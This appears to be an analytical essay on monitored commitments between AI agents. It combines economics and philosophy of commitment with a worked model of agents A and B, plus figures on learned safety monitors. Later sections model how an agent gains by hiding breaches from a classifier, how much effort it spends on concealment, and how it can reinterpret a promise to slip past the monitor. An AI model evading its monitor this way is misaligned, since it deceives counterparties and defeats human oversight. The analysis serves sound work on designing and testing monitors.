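# Why a committed AI agent may evade its own monitor once keeping the commitment becomes costly

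## What is a monitored commitment?

A commitment is an arrangement by which an agent ties itself to a course of action in advance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) counts an actor as committed when going back on the chosen course would be impossible or would leave that actor much worse off. A binding commitment removes the option to break it or imposes a penalty automatically, so nobody has to detect a breach. A monitored commitment leaves the option open and relies on someone detecting a breach and responding to it. For example, a tenant who has promised not to sublet can still do so, and faces consequences only if the landlord finds out.

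AI agents are programs built around a trained model that take actions such as making payments or scheduling work. They have begun to act for one party in dealings with another, and those dealings involve promises. The monitor that checks whether an agent keeps a promise can itself be a trained model, a classifier that reads a record of the agent's behavior and labels the promise as kept or broken. The classifier makes mistakes, and an agent stands to gain from them once keeping its promise becomes burdensome.

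### Why give up options at all

The classic answer comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which describes a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and a seller who knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 or else forfeit $5,000. At any price above $16,000, the house would now cost the buyer more than $21,000, which is more than it is worth. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house, so the buyer gains by having made some of their own choices worse.

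Unlike that bet, which works against the seller, a promise works in the other party's favor. Schelling holds that a bargain needs a promise whenever it leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. He gives the example of a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. Without it, few would have lent the company money or signed a contract with it, though it looks like a burden once a suit arrives.

Schelling identified two weaknesses in promises. The first is that whoever holds a commitment can release the person who made it. The seller of the house, for example, might pay the third party a modest sum to call off the bet. The holder of a promise is the counterparty, the party to whom the agent gave its word, so the agent can ask the counterparty for release and offer a price. The second weakness is that nobody can reliably observe whether some promises have been kept. An employer cannot see whether an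 employee has kept a promise not to steal from inventory, so the employer may have to treat a specified loss of stock as evidence of theft, and the parties then enforce a measure that doesn't quite match what they care about.

### Why not read the promise off the machine

A commitment is credible when others believe that the agent will follow through. People base that belief on law, reputation and long acquaintance. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that early writing on AI safety often assumed that advanced systems could instead check one another's source code. Theorists have shown that agents able to do this can reach better outcomes than agents that cannot, but Hammond and colleagues report that the idea has no practical applications yet.

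The obstacle is that a neural network's behavior comes from its weights rather than from code that someone wrote. The weights are the many numbers that training adjusts, and no particular weight contains the promise. As a comparison, Leskelä notes that researchers have spent years trying to emulate the 302 neurons of a nematode worm and still mostly do not understand the wiring.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, has made progress, but its firmest results concern narrow behaviors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a substantial gap between explaining a behavior in GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, and explaining planning or deception in the most capable systems. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review a more encouraging case in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers had trained a model to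 misbehave on a hidden cue, and simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity detected whether the cue had taken effect, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

That result concerns what a network is doing now, not what it will do in circumstances that have not yet arisen, which is what a promise covers. The counterparty may also have no access to the network's internals. Leskelä adds that being able to interpret an agent's decisions does not make them verifiable in a particular bargain, especially between adversaries or parties of very unequal ability.

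Writing the promise down does not make an agent keep it, as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) observe in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. They propose a gate that runs an action only after checking a proof that the action respects the contract, without looking inside the agent. This creates a binding commitment, but it requires terms precise enough for a machine to check. Parties who lack such terms or such a gate watch the agent's behavior instead.

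### Building and testing a learned monitor

A monitor can be a programmed rule instead of a learned model. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent's provider registers a promise and locks up money to back it. If a user complains and a check of the agent's logged actions confirms a breach, the user gets paid. The check applies a fixed rule, such as that the agent may email only people on a given list. Across three benchmarks, it found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. Many of the misses involved permissions that appeared only in ordinary conversation, where a fixed rule could not use them. Detection rose to 79.8% when the researchers changed the agents' software to record this kind of information in structured form.

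The monitor can be a learned classifier that reads the conversation. Its builders collect records of behavior, label each one as a breach or as compliance, and adjust the classifier's weights until its scores agree with the labels. They also choose the score above which the classifier flags a breach. It is quicker to give a general language model written criteria. Either way, the builders then test the monitor on labeled records they didn't use to build it.

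Suppose such a test has 1,000 records, 100 of them breaches. The numbers here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise broken | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Promise kept | 9 | 891 | 900 |

Recall is the share of actual breaches that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant records that it flags by mistake, here 9 out of 900, or 1%. Lowering the threshold raises both. False alarms matter more than a rate of 1% suggests, because breaches are usually rare. If only one record in 1,000 were a breach, the same monitor would raise about eleven false alarms for every breach it caught. Operators therefore have a reason to accept lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms.

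Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the actions of the company's coding agent and blocks dangerous ones. Its results show a trade-off between missed violations and false alarms. A fast first stage, tuned to err toward blocking, missed 6.6% of the real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. It also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

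That 83% is a rough estimate because it rests on only 52 cases. Real cases are scarce because the agent must attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody must capture and label it. About nine misses in 52 is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The same classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the system caught 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, or 89%, while human reviewers caught 13.6%. The company also warns that the 7% miss rate it measured on deliberately hostile test cases is not the miss rate on real traffic. Recall therefore depends on both the monitor and the set of breaches used to test it.

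The misses also follow a pattern. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it, so it labeled a breach as compliance.

### Agents A and B

Suppose two agents, A and B, share a computing cluster, and A has promised to give B's jobs the same priority as its own. A is the committing policy (in machine learning, a policy is a trained system that turns situations into actions), and B is the counterparty. A has put up a bond of 100, which goes to B if the monitor flags a breach. The monitor catches 90% of the breaches that A does nothing to hide.

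The figures here are invented and share one unit of value. At signing, A would lose 10 by keeping the promise. Later it would lose 50 or, in a harsher version, 70. B loses 60 if the promise is broken. The figures leave out false alarms, which at the rate in the table would reduce A's payoff by an average of 1 whenever it kept its word.

By keeping the promise, A gives up whatever it would gain by breaking it, before any sanction. This gain is A's temptation, written c. The expected sanction, written D, is recall times penalty, or 0.9 × 100 = 90. At signing, c is only 10, so A would lose 90 on average to gain 10 by breaking the promise.

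Now suppose the cost of keeping the promise rises to 50 or 70, for whatever reason. A can keep the promise and bear that cost. It can commit an open breach, which means breaking the promise without hiding anything and accepting the sanction. On average, that leaves A worse off than compliance would, by 40 if the cost is 50 and by 20 if it is 70. A can also ask B for release, usually for a price somewhere around the 60 that B would lose.

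A can also evade, breaking the promise in a way that the monitor misses. It then saves the same 50 or 70 and escapes some or all of the 90. Hiding the breach may take effort and may fail, so what matters to A is the effective sanction, the least that a breach costs when A can try to hide it. If A could only comply or breach openly, the bond would hold it to its promise at every cost in the example, but the option to evade can change that.

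### Breaches that are not evasion

Many broken promises involve no attempt to cheat. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) summarizes a school of thought, associated with Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, that attributes most violations of international treaties to ambiguous terms, limited capacity and changes outside anyone's control. The same causes can arise on the cluster. "Equal priority" might mean equal numbers of jobs or equal hours of machine time, and A may have sincerely picked the reading B did not intend. Half the machines may fail, leaving A unable to run B's jobs on time.

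Anthropic distinguishes similar cases for its coding agent: the agent may overstep while trying to help, misjudge the consequences of an action, be hijacked by planted instructions, or pursue a goal of its own. The company reports that it does not currently see the last case in practice. Its classifier blocks the action in every case, which makes sense if the aim is to prevent damage, but the cause matters when judging whether a monitor will keep working.

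Evasion differs from an honest mistake in how the breach relates to the monitor. An honest mistake would have happened in the same form under a different monitor or none, whereas evasion takes the form it does because the monitor misses that form. The agent need not plan this, since training that rewards unflagged behavior can select breaches that go unflagged. A single missed breach seldom shows whether it was a mistake or evasion, but a pattern of breaches can. As the agent has to give up more to keep its promise, evasive breaches should become more concentrated in the monitor's blind spot, while the share of mistakes that fall there should stay about the same.

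### A record from when the promise was cheap

Downs and colleagues tell a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the district's orchestras. She attends concerts, counts few mistakes, and concludes that rehearsals do not matter. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues argue that high compliance with treaties may likewise show only that most treaties require little of states beyond what they would have done anyway. In their model of a tariff agreement, a short punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even a permanent one cannot sustain a cut much beyond 37%.

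A's early record has the same defect. With a temptation of 10 and a bond of 100, any recall above 10% makes compliance a better choice than open breach. We would therefore see months of perfect behavior whether the monitor's recall was 90% or 15%. At a temptation of 70, 90% recall still deters an open breach, but 15% does not. We also can't tell from the record what sort of agent A is. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical outputs may be carrying out very different computations, so an agent that keeps its promises regardless of temptation can look the same as one that keeps them only when temptation is low, until the temptation rises.

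The monitor's 90% recall may also overstate how well it would catch A's breaches. That figure comes from breaches that testers staged or that happened by accident, and nobody selected them for being hard to see. Suppose the 10% it missed all belong to one blind spot. If all of A's breaches after the change fall there, the same monitor will catch none of them.

Testers can partly address this by staging breaches under simulated pressure or hiring outsiders to look for misses. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier against attacks found by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, Apollo tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, which is evidence that a monitor can improve on cases its builders haven't seen. Simulated pressure is less reliable because, as Barez and colleagues note, a model may recognize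 that it is being evaluated and adjust its behavior. A test in which A only appears to have 70 at stake may therefore show how A acts when it has 10 at stake.

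## Why would an agent that committed sincerely later want out?

Agent A may have meant its promise when it made it. A plan can be the best one at the start but no longer the best when it's time to carry it out, even if the agent's goals haven't changed and nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent.

### How a good plan stops being the best one

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who plans their consumption over a period of time and may reconsider at any point. Strotz argued that this person will generally not follow the plan, even if everything turns out as expected. People give less weight to pleasures and costs that are further in the future. As time passes, these get closer and their weights change, although the person still weighs them by the same rule.

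Suppose someone gives a weight of 1 to today, 0.5 to tomorrow and 0.45 to the day after. A chore would bring 10 units of discomfort tomorrow and 15 units of benefit the day after. Today, they value the chore at 0.45 × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 1.75, so they plan to do it. Tomorrow, the discomfort will count in full and the benefit for half, so they will value the chore at 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 and put it off. Strotz proved that only one pattern of weights always avoids such reversals. In that pattern, each further day multiplies the weight by the same factor k, so the weight at a delay of t days is kᵗ. With k = 0.8, they value the chore at 1.6 today and 2 tomorrow, so they do it as planned.

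An AI agent might not discount the future in this uneven way, but time inconsistency doesn't depend on it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found the same problem for a policymaker who considers the whole future and whose objective is fixed and agreed by everyone. The problem arises because people act early, based on what they expect the policymaker to do later. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people knew the government would never build dams there, they would live elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is worth the expense. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams.

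A simplified version of their model shows where the two points of view part. Let x be what people do first, p the policy that follows, and S(x, p) a measure of how well things turn out. People foresee the policy, so x depends on p. A planner choosing p at the outset looks for the point where

∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dp) = 0.

The second term is the value of influencing people's actions through their expectations. Once people have acted, x is fixed and that term disappears. A policymaker who chooses again at that point solves ∂S/∂p = 0, which usually has a different answer. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this can happen even without a conflict of interests, in a society of identical households.

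### The promise to B, before and after

The same thing can happen on the cluster. Suppose B agreed to pool its machines with A's only because of A's promise, and that the pooling is worth 65 to A. A knows when it signs that keeping the promise will reduce this gain by 10 at first, and might later reduce it by 50 instead. That leaves A with 55 or 15, whereas without the promise it gets nothing. A therefore signs, sincerely planning to keep the promise in either case.

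Then B pools its machines, and A has its 65 whatever it does next. If the effective sanction, which allows for A's attempts to hide a breach, is about 32, breaking the promise leaves A with 65 − 32 = 33. When keeping the promise means giving up 10, A is left with 55, so it keeps the promise. When keeping it means giving up 50, A is left with only 15, which is less than the 33 it would have after breaking it. The 65 is the same either way, so A's choice depends only on whether the temptation, c, exceeds 32.

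A had a motive to break the promise as soon as B pooled its machines, but the sanction outweighed that motive until the cost rose. Kydland and Prescott note that a plan can specify in advance what to do in each circumstance, and A's plan did cover a cost of 50, so better forecasting would not have removed the motive. If A had never imagined such a cost, its wish to get out would partly reflect new information, which is a different problem.

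If B had foreseen this, it might have kept its machines to itself, and A would have got nothing instead of 15. So A has good reason, when it signs, to want its later self to keep the commitment. Philosophers disagree about whether that gives the later self a reason to keep it.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner reads your intention, and you are paid in the morning, hours before you would have to drink. You may then change your mind and keep the money. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging to lose your fortune if you don't drink.

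Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But you know that by tomorrow afternoon, drinking will only make you ill. You therefore expect not to drink, and it is hard to intend something you expect not to do. Kavka concludes that reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe.

If Kavka is right, an A that reasons only from payoffs could not have sincerely promised to accept a loss of 50 while foreseeing that it would lose only 32 by breaking the promise. It could have been sincere only if it overlooked something, such as the possibility of hiding a breach. But Kavka's puzzle rewards the intention itself, which a perfect scanner detects. B has no such scanner and pools its machines based on whatever evidence it has. A could therefore receive the 65 without the intention, and an A that never considered how it would later act could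 promise in good faith.

### Constrained maximization

The philosopher David Gauthier thinks a rational person would drink the toxin. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 1988) summarizes his theory of constrained maximization, which holds that under certain conditions it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximizing one's own utility.

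In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) develops the idea with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would gain if they harvested both fields together. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so once his neighbor has helped him, returning the help would only leave him worse off. The neighbor knows this and is a good judge of sincerity, so if the first farmer decides each act by its consequences from then on, both will harvest alone. Gauthier argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by everything it brings about, including the bargains it makes possible. His test is whether, when the time comes to keep your word, keeping it leaves you better off than if you had never given it. By that test, A should keep its promise if doing so means losing 50, because it still ends up 15 ahead. If keeping the promise means losing 70, A would end up 5 below where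 it started, and Gauthier would call the promise foolish and let A do whatever is now best.

Critics reply that a disposition can be useful to have even if acting on it is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) recounts Derek Parfit's story of a man who, facing an armed robber, takes a drug that makes him irrational so that threats no longer work on him. His ravings are still irrational, even though taking the drug was sensible. Gauthier answers that an account of rationality is worse if good reasoning, as the account defines it, defeats its own purpose.

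Gauthier's own account does not entirely avoid this problem, as he shows with another version of the harvest example. Returning help is worth 8 to the farmer with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, while going without help is worth 5. He would like to make an unconditional promise, since it is worth 6.4 to him on average. But in the unlucky case, keeping it leaves him worse off than if he had never promised, and the test lets him break it. A promise that covers only the lucky case is worth 8 to the neighbor, who would refuse to help because refusing is worth 9. Gauthier's remedy is to apply the test to a general policy of making and keeping promises. If A makes many such promises, the policy's gains can outweigh a loss of 5 on one of them, so that loss need not release A from the promise, but a loss larger than all the policy's gains still would.

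### Resolute and updateless agents

Edward McClennen's resolute agent adopts a plan and later treats it as settling what to do. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), McClennen argues that standard theory treats a rule as only a maxim, and that people who reason this way have to settle for a second-best outcome. According to Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen expects the later self to cooperate because it is not fully independent of the earlier self and has an incentive to honor the resolve when resoluteness gives the best result for both.

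On the cluster, that incentive is hard to find when A decides whether to evade. A already has the 65 and would now do better by evading. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends decision-tree separability, which holds that whether an option is rational depends only on what you can still reach. A can no longer choose not to sign, so on this principle it is irrelevant to A's choice now that signing and keeping the commitment would have been better than not signing. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online post, objects that this treats agents as though they had no memory. In reply to a similar complaint, Gustafsson has said that the agent may remember its earlier options, but that an option it could have taken earlier gives it no reason now.

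Michael Bratman's defense of planning is more modest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that rationality favors sticking to a plan that has no defect, and that we should consider how we will see our choice when the plan ends. For example, someone who spends their retirement savings will regret it, which counts against spending them. This argument helps B less, because an A that evaded successfully would have no regrets about its payoff.

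The updateless view goes further than resolute choice, since it doesn't require the agent to have made a resolution. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have done best across all the situations it might have faced, weighted by their odds before it learned which one came true. It does this even when the policy hurts it in the situation it actually faces. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* defends this by rejecting decision-tree separability, on the grounds that when you choose, you also choose for versions of yourself in circumstances that did not arise.

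Suppose A's costs had an 80% chance of staying at 10 and a 20% chance of rising to 70, and B would pool its machines only if A made a promise it would keep in both cases. Keeping the promise costs A 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 70 = 22 on average, so A can expect 43 from the deal, compared with nothing without it. An updateless A keeps its promise even when the cost rises to 70, which leaves it 5 worse off than if it had never dealt with B.

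Gauthier once held a view close to this but gave it up. He came to think that an agent that carries out its plan after an unlucky turn ignores its new knowledge that the plan has made things worse. The problem is most serious for what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the agent who carried them out. Issuing such a threat might look worthwhile beforehand if it were very unlikely to fail, but if it did fail, an agent that carried it out would be choosing disaster because of odds that no longer apply. An updateless agent must also decide which earlier odds to use, and different starting points can favor different policies.

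### The case for re-planning

An agent that re-plans at every step does what is best from its present position. Strotz thought it irrational to keep following a plan merely because it was once the best one. An agent that re-plans may still consider the entire future at each decision, and Kydland and Prescott find it hard to fault a policymaker who does this. Re-planning also lets the agent use what it has learned. Strotz observed that uncertainty leads people to give something up to keep their options open, and an agent that never revisits its plan cannot use those options.

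A re-planner can also avoid breaking promises. Strotz describes two strategies for someone who foresees their own change of mind. They can precommit, by removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it, or they can choose only among plans they will follow. If A re-plans but can predict its later choices, it could decline to make promises it would break, or offer a larger bond. That might be safer for B than relying on a resolve it cannot inspect. The toxin puzzle gives another argument for re-planning. Many philosophers find it absurd to make yourself ill when the money is already in the bank, and they count it against a theory if it recommends doing so.

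The drawback is that re-planners can do badly by their own standards. In Kydland and Prescott's account of inflation, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when prices rise faster than people expected. A policymaker who re-plans is always tempted to spring such a surprise. People learn to expect it, so the country ends up with high inflation and no fewer people out of work. A defender of re-planning can answer that the policymaker lacked a way to bind later decisions, and that nothing was wrong with the reasoning at each step. I find no argument that settles this—

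and for B the practical matter is how A in fact deliberates, whichever way is rational.

### Three agents with the same promise

A has three versions in this example. The first re-plans based on payoff. The second is resolute and made a plan that covers every cost in the example. The third also re-plans, but it puts a value v of 20 on keeping its word, so it loses about 32 + 20 = 52 if it breaches.

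| | Promise costs 10 | Promise costs 50 | Promise costs 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-plans for payoff | Keeps | Evades | Evades |
| Resolute | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Values its word at 20 | Keeps | Keeps | Evades |

The agent that values its word can keep its promise without an unusual theory of rationality. Kavka allows that people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise could win the million, because their pride would give them a reason to drink the toxin. But the value this agent places on its word, v, is finite, so it will evade if the cost is high enough. At a cost of 50, keeping the promise is better than evading by only 2, and if v were 17 the agent would evade. At a cost of 70, it gains 18 by evading, the same amount the payoff re-planner gains at 50.

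The value v also has to depend on whether the agent breaks its promise, not on whether it gets caught. An agent that cares only about its reputation for honesty loses nothing from an undiscovered breach, so its v adds little protection where B most needs it.

### Why training does not guarantee resolve

Gauthier and McClennen give reasons for wanting to be resolute, but training adjusts a policy's weights toward behavior that scores well, and the policy does not choose how to deliberate by weighing such reasons. At a cost of 10, all three versions of A behave and score alike, so training on low-cost promises gives the resolute version no advantage.

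Training on promises that are costly to keep could favor resolve or work against it, depending on the partners. Suppose keeping the promise costs A 50, and A trains with partners that can predict its later conduct and pool their machines only if it will keep its word. The resolute version of A earns 15, and the version that re-plans for payoff earns nothing. If the partners pool their machines regardless, the re-planner earns 33 by evading while the resolute version still earns 15, so training for payoff pushes A away from resolve. We could not tell which kind of training A had from its assurance that it would keep a promise at any cost, because training also shapes what A says.

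Strotz similarly supposed that upbringing changes some children's tastes, so that they no longer give extra weight to the present, while it teaches others only to behave consistently, so that they lapse when the old weighting briefly takes over. He was writing about people, and a neural network may not have older tastes underneath its training. Still, good behavior while promises are easy to keep, like A's early record, fits either result.

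### Keeping the words and changing the meaning

An agent can also escape a promise without deciding to break it, by concluding that the promise did not cover the present case. Gauthier accepts that people may reasonably change their minds when the situation differs significantly from what they had reasonably anticipated. This exception is sensible but also convenient for A. When demand surges and the cost rises to 50, A can reason that "equal priority" was always meant for ordinary loads, and give B equal treatment only at quiet hours, at a cost of, say, 15.

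Neither resolve nor valuing honesty reliably prevents this. A resolute agent sticks to its plan, but it still has to work out what the plan was. An agent with v = 20 loses the 20 only if it regards its conduct as a breach. The monitor may flag the new reading, in which case A could lose the bond. A therefore benefits only from a less demanding reading that the monitor also accepts. An agent that settles on a reading for that reason is evading the monitor, even if it has come to believe the reading.

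In an example from Gauthier, a buyer offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50. Once the buyer has the object, he reasons that the offer was a mistake and that he need not honor it. Gauthier rejects this because nobody would deal with a buyer who paid only when the offer still looked like the best he could have made. Similarly, B would not have pooled its machines in return for a promise that meant whatever A later found convenient. An honest reading of the promise is the one B could reasonably rely on when it pooled its machines.

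A's sincerity is weak evidence here, since people deceive themselves when it suits them and a trained policy might do something similar. Stronger evidence would be that A told B its reading before acting on it, or had applied the same reading when it favored B. The parties can also write exceptions into the promise at signing, for example by halving B's share when demand passes a stated level. That leaves A less room to reinterpret, but B gets a weaker promise and the parties cannot list every circumstance in advance.

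## When does evading the monitor pay?

Whether A keeps its promise or evades the monitor depends on how easily it can lower the monitor's recall. Economists have studied the same choice in people who break the law and then try to hide it. A small model from that literature shows when A gains by evading, and how much.

### An offender who does not hide

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) analyzes crime with the economist's ordinary theory of choice. A person commits an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. In Becker's account, criminals differ from other people in the costs and benefits they face, but need not differ in basic motivation. If the offender cares only about average outcomes, the expected cost of an offense is the probability of conviction multiplied by the fine. On the cluster, A therefore breaks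 its promise only when c is greater than D, which is 90.

Becker used this rule to argue for high fines and less policing, since catching offenders takes police and courts, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to another. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection. A $10,000 fine with a 10% chance needs much less policing and deters just as well, because the expected fine is still $1,000. The state can keep raising the fine and cutting policing until the fine equals everything the offender owns. By the same reasoning, B could switch to a cheaper monitor that catches only 10% of breaches and ask A for a bond of 900.

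That exchange leaves deterrence unchanged only if the offender is indifferent to risk. Judges often hold that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and Becker showed that this follows if offenders like risk. He cites estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich for seven felonies, in which the probability and severity of punishment both reduced offending, and probability usually had the larger effect. A trained policy may not like risk, since its attitude to risk comes from its training. The example assumes that A is indifferent to risk.

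### An offender who hides

In Becker's model, offenders cannot change the probability of conviction. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, lets them pay to lower it, as a driver does by buying a radar detector. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, built a broader theory on this idea. Sanchirico points out that if the fine is $100,000, an offender saves an expected $1,000 by cutting the chance of detection by one percentage point. If the fine doubles, so does the saving. A larger sanction discourages offenses, but it also gives anyone who still offends a reason to hide more carefully.

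Suppose that A can spend effort e on hiding a breach. Effort here means anything A gives up to make the breach harder to detect, such as machine time or the extra value of a more convenient breach. Suppose also that this effort lowers the monitor's recall from 0.9 to

0.9 × exp(−e/k),

where exp is the exponential function and k measures how hard the monitor is to evade. Every k units of effort cut recall to about 37% of what it was. With k = 10, spending 10 lowers recall from 90% to 33%, and spending 20 lowers it to 12%. The formula is invented, but it has a property that Sanchirico also assumes: offenders use their most productive methods first, so each further unit of effort achieves less.

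A's total cost of breaking the promise is its effort plus the sanction it still expects:

e + D × exp(−e/k).

One more unit of effort costs 1 and reduces the expected sanction by (D/k) × exp(−e/k). A should keep adding effort until the reduction is also 1, which happens at

e = k × ln(D/k),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The sanction A still expects at that point is exactly k. Adding the two gives the effective sanction,

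S = k × (1 + ln(D/k)).

This holds when D is greater than k. If D is k or less, A loses at least as much as it saves from even the first unit of effort, so it does not hide and S equals D.

With D = 90 and k = 10, A spends about 22 on hiding. Recall falls to 10%, which leaves an expected sanction of 10, so S is about 32. A monitor that catches nine in ten unhidden breaches therefore deters A only about a third as much as it would if A could not hide. Sanchirico defines the effective sanction in the same way and notes that it can never exceed the expected sanction without hiding, because an offender can always choose not to hide.

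### Three ranges of temptation

If keeping the promise costs A less than 32, A keeps it. Between 32 and 90, A breaks the promise, but only because it can evade the monitor. Above 90, A would break the promise even if it could hide nothing, but it still hides the breach because it would lose less by hiding than the 90 it would otherwise lose. At costs of 50 and 70, A gains 18 and 38 by evading, while Becker's rule predicts that A keeps its word in both cases.

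The temptation c determines whether A breaks the promise, but it does not appear in the formula for e. The effort A puts into hiding depends on the penalty and the difficulty of hiding. A spends the same 22 whether it stands to save 50, 70 or 200, so B could not tell from a carefully hidden breach that A had a lot at stake.

Under the formula, a penalty can also be too small to be worth hiding from. With a bond of 11, D is just under 10 and A breaches openly. If keeping the promise costs 50, A breaks it whether the bond is 11 or 100. B loses 60 per breach and collects about 10 on average in both cases, but the monitor flags 90% of breaches with the smaller bond and only 10% with the larger one. The larger bond deters A when keeping the promise costs between 10 and 32. Above that range, it brings B no more money than the smaller bond, and the monitor misses most of A's breaches.

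### Raising the penalty

Doubling the bond to 200 raises S only from 32 to 39, because A spends 29 on hiding instead of 22 and recall falls to 5%. As Sanchirico explains, an offender who has already chosen the best amount of hiding gains nothing from a small change in it, so a slightly larger penalty raises the effective sanction only in proportion to the remaining chance of detection. When recall after hiding is 10%, each extra unit of bond adds 0.1 to S. As the bond grows, recall falls and each unit adds less.

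The bonds that would just deter A show how quickly this becomes impractical.

| Cost of keeping the promise | Bond needed if A cannot hide | Bond needed if A can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 50 | 56 | 607 |
| 70 | 78 | about 4,480 |

A would have to lock up about 4,480 to back a promise whose breach costs B 60.

Malik concluded that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. A fine transfers money to someone who can still spend it, but resources used for hiding are lost. If keeping the promise costs 50 and the bond rises from 100 to 200, A still breaks the promise and wastes 7 more on hiding.

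Sanchirico argues that this waste is large in practice, though he concedes that systematic evidence is scarce. He compares the roughly 4,000 positions at the US Securities and Exchange Commission with the 12,500 members of an association of criminal defense lawyers. The association told the Supreme Court that deflecting investigations was part of a lawyer's job. A litigation opponent accused the chip maker Rambus of holding an annual "shred day" to destroy documents. Hiding also wastes effort in less visible ways, because people who avoid putting things in writing forget what they agreed and have to redo work.

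In the model, a larger bond never makes A break a promise it would otherwise have kept, but this isn't true in general. *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) shows that heavier punishment can lead to more crime. Suppose A has five promises to keep. Breaking one would save it 100, and breaking each of the others would save it 20. It can breach openly, or pay 130 once for a way of hiding that works every time. If the expected sanction is 45 per breach, A does best by openly breaking only the most valuable promise, which leaves it 55 ahead. Hiding would let it break all five, but would leave it only 180 − 130 = 50 ahead. If the expected sanction doubles to 90, the open breach leaves A only 10 ahead, so it pays to hide and breaks all five promises undetected.

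*Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* (Langlais, 2008) qualifies Malik's conclusion by identifying a case in which the maximum fine is efficient. In this case, offenders' hiding and public spending on detection are strategic complements, meaning that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile, and hiding responds more to how often sanctions are imposed than to how heavy they are. Rare, heavy sanctions then lead to less hiding than frequent, light ones.

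A is on the boundary of this condition because its effort depends only on D, the product of recall and penalty. Replacing a bond of 100 and recall of 90% with a bond of 900 and recall of 10% leaves A's effort at 22 and S at 32, so B could follow Becker's advice and save money on the monitor. But a cheaper monitor is probably also easier to evade. If k fell from 10 to 5, S would drop to about 19.

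Langlais also finds that tougher policies can produce fewer arrests while crime rises. B could similarly mistake a drop in flags for a drop in breaches. When the bond doubles and keeping the promise costs 50, the share of breaches that the monitor flags falls from 10% to 5%. B would see half as many flags even though A broke the promise as often as before.

### Punishing the concealment

If A hides because of the penalty, B might add a separate penalty for hiding. Sanchirico's main objection is that a penalty for covering up a breach gives A a reason to cover up the cover-up, and each further penalty creates the same problem again. In Sanchirico's example, a court ordered the bank Morgan Stanley to hand over emails in a fraud case, and the bank stonewalled. The court then ordered it to hand over documents about the stonewalling, and it stonewalled again.

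Giving every level of concealment the same penalty does not solve this. In Sanchirico's example, an offender can spend $1,000 covering up a cover-up, which lowers the chance of punishment for the original cover-up by two percentage points but adds one point to the chance of punishment for the new one. If the fine for each is $400,000, the offender's expected fines fall by $4,000. If both fines rise to $1,000,000, they fall by $10,000, so the increase encourages the behavior it was meant to stop. Each level would need a heavier penalty than the one below, without end, and investigators would have to tell the levels apart. American law does roughly the opposite. Sanchirico estimated that the federal guidelines of the time gave a typical first offender 18 months for obstructing justice, about six more for obstructing that prosecution, and apparently nothing for any further level.

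Penalties for hiding a breach are still useful despite the regress. Sanchirico accepts that they help deter the underlying offense, since they make it more expensive to get away with. Suppose A forfeits a second bond of 100 if it is caught hiding a breach, and that the hiding is as easy to detect and as hard to conceal as the breach itself. Hiding then costs A another 32, which brings S to 64. This deters A when keeping the promise costs 50, but not when it costs 70. If A still evades, it now spends 44 on concealment instead of 22.

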